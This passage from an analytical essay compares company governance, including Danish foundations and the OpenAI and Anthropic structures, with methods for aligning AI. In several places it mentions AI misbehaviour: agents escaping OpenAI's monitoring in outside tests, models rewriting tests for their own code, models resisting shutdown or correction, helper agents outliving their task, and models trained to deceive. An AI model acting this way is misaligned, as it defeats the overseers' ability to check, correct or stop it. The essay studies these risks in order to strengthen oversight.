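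Companies did best when some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. Companies with no shared directors did worse, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about the business.

Few companies changed their structure during the study, so Hansmann and Thomsen could not show what happens when one does. Profitable companies may find it easier to pay for a separate office and outside directors. As a check, they calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the companies. These scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while 1998 profits did not, which makes it less likely that profits caused the structure.

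Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, extended the evidence to 296 listed companies around the world, 97 of them foundation-owned, from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-owned companies had a return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. Selection could explain this difference, since founders may give thriving companies to foundations and sell or close the others. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and a founder could hardly have predicted profits so far ahead. They still conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not superior. Several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped pay for the research.

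In Hansmann and Thomsen's simple comparison, foundation-owned companies with listed shares earned more than those without. But when Schröder and Thomsen matched companies by size and industry, the listed ones earned about 3.4 percentage points less and invested less. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders press for short-term profit even when the foundation has control.

Profit figures show whether protection from shareholders wastes money, but not whether a company has kept to its purpose, on which there is less evidence. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) found that foundation-owned companies had higher environmental and social ratings than similar companies, and kept up this work during the 2008 financial crisis. Such ratings are a weak proxy for a company's effect on the world, as Allcott and colleagues' estimates suggested. Schröder and Thomsen also found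 weak statistical evidence that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs in the crisis.

### Protection from shareholders and protection from correction

Any arrangement that stops shareholders from replacing directors who defend the purpose also stops them from replacing directors who are incompetent or have misunderstood the purpose. Hart and Zingales think this drawback is tolerable in a charity, where most decisions are about which causes to support, but often too serious in a business, where competence matters more. AI developers face a similar choice, since a model that holds firmly to the goals it learned early in training may resist both people who want to misuse it and developers who discover that the goals were wrong.

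Etsy, an American online marketplace for handmade goods, was known for its social commitments but had little to protect them. It held a certificate for them from the nonprofit B Lab when it listed its shares in 2015. It lost money in 2016, and the next year a hedge fund with a small stake campaigned for change. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut about a fifth of its staff. B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certificate, and Etsy gave up the certificate instead.

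Etsy's share price then rose several-fold. Someone who valued the original mission could see the episode as amoral drift, a shareholder could see it as the overdue correction of a badly run company, and both may be right. If a foundation had controlled Etsy, the old managers might have preserved the mission but continued to lose money.

Denmark's savings banks had the opposite problem. A 1988 law allowed them to become listed companies controlled by foundations, and required bank directors to make up more than half of each foundation's board. The people who ran a bank were therefore largely supervising themselves. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor supervision by the foundations. In 2011 the Danish parliament removed the requirement for overlapping boards.

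Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. Stable management could help a company keep promises to its staff, but it could also let a mediocre chief executive stay too long.

Directors who are shielded from shareholders can still come under pressure from others. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and suppliers who own shares can push a company towards profit even if they have no control over the board. They can threaten to leave or to withhold something essential to the company, and nothing in a founder's charter or trust lets her make them stay.

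A founder can, however, give someone other than the shareholders or directors the power to correct the company. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, so the directors do not choose their own successors. The academy has no shares to sell to a bidder, though it has some interest of its own because the foundation spends much of its income on scientific research.

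## What have OpenAI and Anthropic shown about binding a company to a mission?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build a technology they considered dangerous, and doubted that an ordinary profit-seeking company could be trusted with it. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, became a public benefit corporation and gave a trust the right to choose most of its board. So far, only OpenAI has had an open fight between its managers and the people responsible for protecting its mission.

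### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. As a nonprofit, it had no shareholders, so the bidder in Hart and Zingales's model would have had no shares to buy. Its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, which was to develop AI that benefits the public.

OpenAI's founders came to believe that to compete they needed far more money than donors would give. In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, which sold stakes to investors and gave them to employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* lists the limits they placed on it. Investors' profits were capped at up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also promised that investors would have no claim on licences to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI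 that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The cap was so high that it would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. At 100 times the investment, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion on its reported $13 billion before the nonprofit received the excess. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, when investors already valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars and the cap was starting to look relevant.

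### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Microsoft also helped negotiate Altman's return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left, and their replacements came largely from government and the technology industry.

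Accounts of the board's motives differ. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, and had done so because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was worried about product safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what happens when directors try to stop a dangerous release. It is much better evidence about the limits of a board's power, because the directors' decision was reversed within a week even though they had the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive and no shareholder could vote them out.

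### The 2025 conversion and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake but given up control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, OpenAI decided the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion on October 28. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises steeply. Microsoft received about 27 percent.

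The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also made commitments to the two attorneys general that go beyond the law on public benefit corporations. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. These terms give public officials a way to hold the company to its purpose, whereas Delaware's statute leaves that to large shareholders.

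The foundation's independence is harder to judge. At the time of the conversion, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI promised that at least two would not within a year. The overlap was far greater than at the most successful Danish companies and resembled that at Denmark's savings banks. The foundation also has a financial interest in growth. With a 26 percent stake, it gains $26 billion for every $100 billion increase in the company's value. It can spend that money on good causes, but it would lose some of it if it held back a profitable model.

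The attorneys general can also change their minds. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if its structure kept it from getting a good price when it listed its shares. Attorneys general do sometimes intervene, as Pennsylvania's did to stop the sale of Hershey, but OpenAI's promises depend on successive officeholders caring enough to enforce them.

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now owns a competing AI company, sued in 2024 to enforce the mission, alleging that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose by making money from its technology with Microsoft. Delaware law does not let donors sue a charity's directors for neglecting their duties, so he had to argue that OpenAI had wronged him in other ways. In February 2025, a group he led offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, which refused. The next month, a federal judge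 declined to halt the conversion. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

The failed bid is a point in favour of the structure. A listed company with scattered shareholders might have had to sell to the highest bidder, whereas OpenAI's directors could reject the bid. But the structure had not protected an earlier board from pressure by the company's staff.

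### Anthropic's trust

In 2023, Anthropic argued that a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public interest but are not accountable to the public for doing so, and it presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a remedy. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They hold a special share that lets them elect directors.

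The trustees' one-year terms could help or hurt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that trustees who serve briefly have less time to become loyal to the managers. But Hansmann and Thomsen's research suggests that foundations do well when their directors think of themselves as owners, and trustees who expect to leave in a year may not think that way.

The trust was slow to use its power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated from the 2024 charter that the trust would be able to choose three of the five directors by 2025 at the latest. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the trust's actual majority to April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug maker Novartis. By then the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them.

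The trust soon lost that majority among sitting directors, though it still held a majority of the seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026), points out that one of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by October 7, more than four months later. His departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

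Outsiders also could not read the trust's rules. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint, was public in early October. The missing documents matter most for working out who can abolish the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who advised Anthropic, describes a check by a supermajority of shareholders, with a threshold that rises over time as the technology becomes more powerful. The charter contains no such mechanism, so loops infers that it must be in the trust agreement.

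Critics disagree about whether this escape route is a flaw. The law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) compared the governance of the two companies. Fortune reports that they prefer Anthropic's model but do not think it has resolved the tension between investors and the mission. The main difference, according to Fortune, is that a supermajority of investors can end Anthropic's trust. Investors would be glad of that power if the trustees became incompetent or fanatical, but they could also use it if the trustees blocked a dangerous but lucrative product.

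### Who holds the votes after the listing

Anthropic changed how it is controlled when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on October 26, calls the structure "novel". The structure divides the common stock into five classes. The public can buy only one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

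| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

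The founders' single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders combined on general questions, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. A founder who relies on shares with ten votes each loses influence as she sells them, but the Class F share carries no claim on profits, so its voting power does not shrink when the founders sell or give away their other stock.

Public shareholders therefore cannot replace the board or accept a hostile bid unless the founders agree. This protects strongly against the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model, but it protects whatever the founders want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them remain, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is weakest when founders and staff agree,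 the same combination that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust would gain real control only after enough founders had left.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its first trustees came mostly from the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Recent additions include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure. Eminent outsiders may stand up to a chief executive more easily than people from the founders' circle would, but they may also be slower to recognise a technical danger.

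### What the prospectus promises

The filing describes Anthropic's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Like any public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance this aim against other interests, and the filing does not give it priority over them. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is stricter on paper about safety and security, because it requires directors not to consider shareholders' financial interests on those issues.

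The wording about the trust is also cautious. The trust "generally" has authority over its directors, and Anthropic created it to "help ensure" a responsible balance. Some of this is the ordinary caution of securities lawyers, since investors can sue when a company breaks a promise. But these passages contain no rule for when Anthropic would give up revenue for safety.

Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports a similar criticism from experts, that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if the public benefit became costly.

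Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledges are large, but they do not change how the company makes its money. By Hart and Zingales's reasoning, charity can make up for a harm only if money can undo it, and donations could not undo an AI catastrophe. The pledges may even give the founders an unselfish reason to want a higher share price.

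Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, and banks took up an option on 147 million more, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep roughly $117 billion after costs, including money from a private share sale at the same time.

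Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though they had read about the trust, the founders' control and the duty to balance profit with other aims. As with Veeva's conversion to a public benefit corporation, this does not show that investors would accept lower profits for the sake of the mission. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company would probably ask shareholders for patience during its first years on the market while it spent billions.

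### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. Their founders worried about shareholders, who are few and have limited power in a private start-up. The paper sees a greater threat in "superstakeholders", who hold a valuable stake in the company's future profits and also supply something it cannot do without. A research team that dislikes a decision can leave together, and a cloud company can stop providing computers, which gives them more leverage than shareholders, who can complain or sell.

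Start-ups create superstakeholders because they are short of cash. AI researchers and computing power are scarce and expensive, so a young company pays for them partly in shares. Employees who receive only a salary and suppliers who are only owed money would normally prefer a stable company to a risky one. A large block of shares gives employees and suppliers a reason to favour the riskier, more profitable course.

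The events of November 2023 fit this account. OpenAI's employees expected to sell some of their shares at a price valuing the company at $80 billion or more, up from $29 billion earlier that year. After Altman's dismissal, investors began to withdraw from the sale, and some considered valuing their stakes at zero. Microsoft also had a large investment to protect. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

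The evidence does not single out money as the cause, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concedes that its account is partly speculation. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had barely explained its decision. Nearly everyone signed the letter threatening to leave, presumably including recent hires with few shares, so money is unlikely to have been the only motive. Microsoft's job offers may have mattered more than anyone's shares, because they made the threat believable.

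Later events support the part of the argument about suppliers. Zinner reports that Google paid about $10 billion for stock at Anthropic's listing, and Broadcom about $1 billion. Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Since Anthropic reserves its non-voting shares mainly for business partners, these companies have more influence by supplying chips and credit than by voting as shareholders.

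But suppliers can push a company towards growth without owning shares. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. A company with commitments that large has to keep its revenue growing to meet them. Creditors favour caution when a borrower can already pay, but they have reason to want growth when repayment depends on it. The superstakeholder argument may therefore put too much weight on who owns stock.

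Employees push for profit less consistently. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

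These resignations drew public attention but had far less effect than the 2023 letter, because a board can replace one researcher but not almost the whole staff in a weekend. On October 8, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If many left at once, the companies would find it harder to build their next models, but if only a few did, the companies would carry on without the employees most likely to object.

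*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers some remedies aimed at superstakeholders. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if there were accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, though. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Anthropic's trust could judge whether the goals were met, since its trustees have no shares.

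Another remedy is to borrow money and pay suppliers and staff in cash. Under one proposed kind of bond, the company would not have to repay the money if it achieved its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's stake. Both depend on lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and there are probably too few of them to pay for a leading AI company's computers.

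### Tallarita's case for public regulation

Tallarita argued in an article soon after Altman's return that no company's internal rules can deal with catastrophic risk from AI. Matteo Gatti explains the reasoning in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

Tallarita argues that however tightly a nonprofit binds a company, a rival can hire the company's staff and use what they know without the same restrictions. Microsoft came close to doing this in 2023, which would have amounted to buying OpenAI without paying its owners. Tallarita also argues that even if lawyers could write a perfect ban on putting profit first, a company under that ban would attract less capital than one with a vaguer, weaker commitment.

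Tallarita's last step concerns residual control, the right to decide matters that a contract doesn't cover. That right would be worth little if the company could no longer control its AI, because the board couldn't make the system shut down. He concludes that governments need "extraordinary legal controls", like those on nuclear weapons and biological hazards. In the meantime, he wants companies to keep experimenting, for instance by choosing directors with more diverse views than usual and expecting them to spend more time on the job.

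Events since 2023 only partly support the point about investors. OpenAI justified its conversion by saying that donations and capped profits could not cover its costs, as Tallarita would have predicted. But Anthropic raised more in its listing than any company before it, despite the trust. Tallarita could answer that investors accepted the trust because its rules left so much undecided. His argument about people and knowledge is stronger, since it applies however a company is organised.

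Gatti adds that the lawyers who would have to write stricter rules work for managers and investors, so the public may have no one representing it. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a November podcast for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) asked Tallarita about Anthropic's filing. They discussed the trust, the share classes and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. None of these features resolves Tallarita's original objection, because they bind only Anthropic.

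### What rivals allow each other to do

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful competitor without making anyone safer. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will slow the development of leading models only if the whole industry does. That may be sound reasoning in a race, but it means that Anthropic's mission does not commit it to slow down first, however well the trust protects that mission.

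Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, since customers usually end up paying more for less. On September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim is unproven, and public statements in favour of the same policy do not prove that rivals made a deal. Still, such lawsuits give cautious lawyers a reason to keep safety staff at different companies from talking to each other.

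Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use safety as cover for a cartel. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, since no company would need its rivals' agreement.

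The federal government has instead relied on promises. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they had until December 31 to do so, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards they must meet. They will also be choosing the firms that audit them, as Enron did when it hired Arthur Andersen.

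Outside checks can still be useful when the inspectors get real access. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. It could fix that problem without giving up a product, so the case does not show what would happen if auditors recommended an expensive delay.

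### How much two companies can show

OpenAI and Anthropic are a small sample, and they are closely related. They share an industry, a country and a decade, and Anthropic's founders designed its structure after working at OpenAI. Researchers studying Danish foundations had many more companies to compare, some of which had been under the same foundation for generations. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for about two weeks, and OpenAI had been a public benefit corporation for little more than a year.

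One failure is nevertheless enough to refute the general claim that a board is safe from commercial pressure if it answers to no shareholders and has full power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board met both conditions in November 2023 and still lost. Anyone designing a similar structure now has to explain why the staff and the main supplier would accept an unwelcome decision.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret because the trust has not publicly overruled the managers. The managers may have kept to the mission, or the trustees may have settled disagreements in private or not been paying attention. The vacant board seat suggests that the trustees were in no hurry to use their power, but they may have been looking for the right person.

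A decision that required a visible sacrifice would be more informative. Examples would be OpenAI's safety committee refusing to release a model while a competitor sold something similar, or Anthropic's trust removing a director against the founders' wishes. Even then, outsiders would need to know what the committee or trust had been told and who could overrule it, which in Anthropic's case would require the company to publish its trust's rules.

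## Which methods carry over between corporate governance and AI alignment?

OpenAI and Anthropic each combined several methods to hold themselves to a mission, and ordinary companies do the same with their managers. Companies pay managers for results, monitor them, divide power among them, and can sue or dismiss them. Each of these methods has a counterpart in AI, though each relies on an assumption that may be true of managers but not of AI models.

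| Tool | In a company | Closest AI counterpart | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive pay | Bonuses and shares | Rewards in training | The agent wants what the principal offers |
| Monitoring and audit | Reviews, accounts, outside auditors | Activity logs, tests, AI monitors | The overseer can follow and judge the work |
| Separation of powers | A board checks the managers | One model acts, another approves | The checker does not share the fault |
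| Duties of loyalty and care | Courts penalise self-dealing and neglect | Training on whose interests come first | The agent understands the duty and has a reason to keep it |
| Liability | The company pays for harm its staff do | The developer or user pays | A court can find someone responsible who can pay |
| Removal | The board dismisses the chief executive | The operator switches the system off | The agent cannot resist, and the principal can do without it |

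### Incentive pay

A company that pays its chief executive in shares relies on her wanting to be richer. Kolt argues that this approach transfers badly to AI agents, because they do not value money unless somebody makes them. Developers could build an agent that cared about its own wealth, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who observed that this would create a conflict of interest between the agent and its user, which is the problem the law of agency tries to solve.

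The closest equivalent to pay in AI training is the reward a model receives, but it works differently. A bonus gives a banker a reason to sell more without changing what she wants. A training reward is a score used to adjust the model's internal numbers so that whatever earned the score becomes more likely. A developer therefore doesn't have to offer the model enough to keep it from leaving for a competitor, which is a large part of setting executive pay. The danger of rewarding only part of a job, described in the multitask model, applies to both.

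Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A customer service agent may misstate the company's policy when asked an unfamiliar question, and a bonus would not fix that. This point has weakened as agents have improved. When a model rewrites the tests for its own code, for example, the problem is not a lack of skill.

### Monitoring and audit

Principals usually know less than their agents, both before hiring them and after the work is done. Kolt finds the same problem with AI. A company may not know whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and may be unable to tell afterwards how well it did.

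Speed and scale also make AI agents harder to monitor. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, an employee who can check 60 in that time sees 0.6 percent of them. Kolt also cites the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who pointed out that having people check a system built to outperform them is circular.

Auditors and courts also want to know why an agent acted. If a manager closes a factory, investigators can question her and read her emails. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post on misalignment argues that audits and testimony suit AI poorly, because it may be impossible to trace how a model reached a recommendation. The post proposes that developers of high-stakes systems document their reward functions and training, and run stress tests like those banks undergo.

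A manager's reasons can also be hard to establish, since she may lie about them or not know them. Kolt notes that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which few employees do. An investigator may therefore have a better record of what an AI agent did than of what a manager did, even if the agent's reasons remain obscure.

Developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so monitoring is no longer limited by human speed. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous. The monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch, and people who trust the monitors may stop checking the agents. Monitoring also only finds problems, so somebody still has to act on them.

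### Separation of powers

Companies divide authority so that nobody can both do something harmful and approve it. In a well-run accounts department, for example, one person authorises a payment and another records it.

Weitzel applied multitiered governance, in which one level of an organisation oversees another, to AI systems and compared them with single-agent systems. He reports that the layered structure improved both control and performance.

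The result shows that a structure borrowed from companies can help, but not that layers help in general or that other corporate tools would work as well. A comparison with a single agent cannot by itself separate the benefit of the hierarchy from that of using more agents. Better performance for the user can also come with worse treatment of outsiders, as it did in Shen and colleagues' AI organisations.

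A second check is much more useful if it is independent of the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of harmful plans. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of harmful plans get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, 10 percent still get through. Directors can be too friendly with one another, but they at least differ in training, experience and reputation, while copies of one model do not. A developer can use another company's model as the reviewer, but models trained on much of the same text may still make some of the same mistakes.

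### Duties of loyalty and care

An agent, someone who acts for another person (the principal), often owes a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the principal's interests first. According to Kolt, American agency law forbids an agent to take a private benefit from deals made for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else's ends. This duty is one of the law's main answers to incomplete contracts because it covers cases that nobody foresaw, so the principal does not have to list every possible betrayal in advance.

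Kolt discusses several ways to adapt the duty to AI. An agent could be required to tell its user about conflicts of interest and to keep the user's information confidential. Regulators could presume that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. The law also requires human agents to check with the principal in some circumstances. Researchers have tried to build AI agents that remain uncertain about what the user wants, so that they have a reason to ask. But an agent that asked about everything would save its user little work.

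A disclosure rule is harder to apply to an AI model. A human agent must tell the principal any important facts the agent knows or should know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what information a model has or whether its reports of that information are accurate.

The duty of loyalty assumes that an agent may be tempted to serve its own interests, but with AI, the company behind the agent may be the one tempted. A model with no interests can still pass a user's confidential information to its developer for marketing or for training new models. Kolt also describes a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's agent when the same company runs both. Rules against conflicts of interest are useful, but they have to bind the company as well as the model.

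Kolt wants AI agents to promote a wider range of interests than those of their users alone. An agent that runs an online shop and serves only its user might discriminate unfairly on price or buy goods that do great environmental damage. Kolt notes that a trustee may also have to treat several beneficiaries impartially. But a trustee normally knows who the beneficiaries are, and they can sue. The people an AI agent affects may have no such remedy, a weakness that Bebchuk and Tallarita also saw in stakeholder governance.

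Kolt leaves open whose interests should count, and concedes that translating loyalty into a form a machine can follow is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. Developers can therefore take from fiduciary law a well-tested description of loyal conduct and centuries of cases to train and test models on, but not a method for making a model loyal.

The duty of care transfers more easily because people can continue to hold it. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, Delaware directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. A 2023 case involving McDonald's extended the duty to senior officers. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) applies these cases to companies adopting AI and argues that the risk of personal liability begins before a company starts using the tool. Shareholders rarely win such claims, so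 the duty may do more to prompt boards to ask about AI than to punish boards that fail to ask.

### Liability

Companies are liable for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work. This liability compensates victims and gives the company a reason to supervise its staff. A court could not usefully fine an AI agent, which owns nothing, but it can make the people and companies behind the agent pay. Liability therefore needs less adaptation than incentive pay, because it acts on people and companies that want to keep their money.

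The court first has to work out what happened. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. Even now, what looks like one agent is often several running copies based on more than one model.

Someone then has to decide which company pays, since one firm may design a model, another may build a product from it, and a third may use the product. Under agency law, a principal who exercises less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for what it does. Kolt warns that AI operators could exploit this by failing to control their systems. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He also points to the liability of principals for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, a rule that could cover AI developers and users.

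Courts have shown little sympathy for companies that blame their AI systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian decision rejecting Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Kolt doubts whether the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents that behave unpredictably. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and companies now know that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions. On this view, the unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a company cannot use it as an excuse.

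Many financial offences require intent, which raises a different difficulty. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI system time its share buybacks. The system settles on a pattern that nobody planned but that is indistinguishable from insider trading. The post suggests basing liability on outcomes, as the law already does for some dangerous products. Companies would then have a reason to look for such behaviour before using a system. *Law at the Speed of AI* cautions that if companies cannot trace and insure the risk, strict liability could discourage them from using AI agents at all.

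On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation after a series of alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may show how courts judge a developer's precautions. But it cannot solve the problem that some harms are too large for a company to pay for, which also arose in Canada's tobacco litigation.

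### Removing the agent

A principal can normally end an agent's authority at any time. Legally, the principal only has to say so, but in practice this can fail, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

An AI system has no right to notice and no colleagues who will resign in protest, and its operator can often go back to an earlier version. Kolt sees two obstacles to switching off an agent. Doing so may be very costly if, for example, a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist. The risk of resistance also counts against trying to deter AI agents with punishment, because an agent that valued its freedom enough to fear losing it would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

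To shut down an AI agent fully, a principal also has to know which helpers it has created. The law generally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the two cannot communicate. An AI agent can create helpers during an ordinary task, and these may keep running after the first agent has stopped. A similar rule for AI, with a register of every helper, would make shutdown more reliable.

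### What developers can do that owners cannot

A company can dismiss a dishonest manager but cannot change her character, so shareholders have to work with the managers they can hire. An AI developer can change the agent itself. If a model gives dangerous advice, the developer can retrain it and replace every copy.

Developers can also test an agent far more thoroughly. Suppose a model would accept a bribe once in every 1,000 opportunities. A company could employ a manager like that for years without finding out. A developer can copy the model and offer it 3,000 simulated bribes, none of which it remembers from one test to the next. The chance that it accepts at least one is:

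1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Copying a model also spreads any fault the tests miss. A model that is later offered a million real bribes would accept about 1,000 of them.

Some experiments on AI models would be impossible with people. An owner could not make a manager dishonest to test whether auditors would notice, but Kolt describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to deceive and then checked whether safety training removed the deception.

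Developers can read some of a model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes out before acting. Kolt cautions that this written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reaches its decisions, and can grow too long for anyone to follow. Testing is also limited, because leading models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, even though the company had full access to them.

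These powers also belong mostly to developers. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually cannot examine its training data or internal activity, and may learn little about its safety tests. The bank's position with the model is much like that of shareholders with a chief executive.

### Treating models as powerful insiders

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), wants companies in the bank's position to treat AI models as they would any powerful insider. He assumes only that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, not that models are malicious. Companies have spent decades learning to manage that risk in people by verifying their identities, limiting their access, recording what they do and containing any damage.

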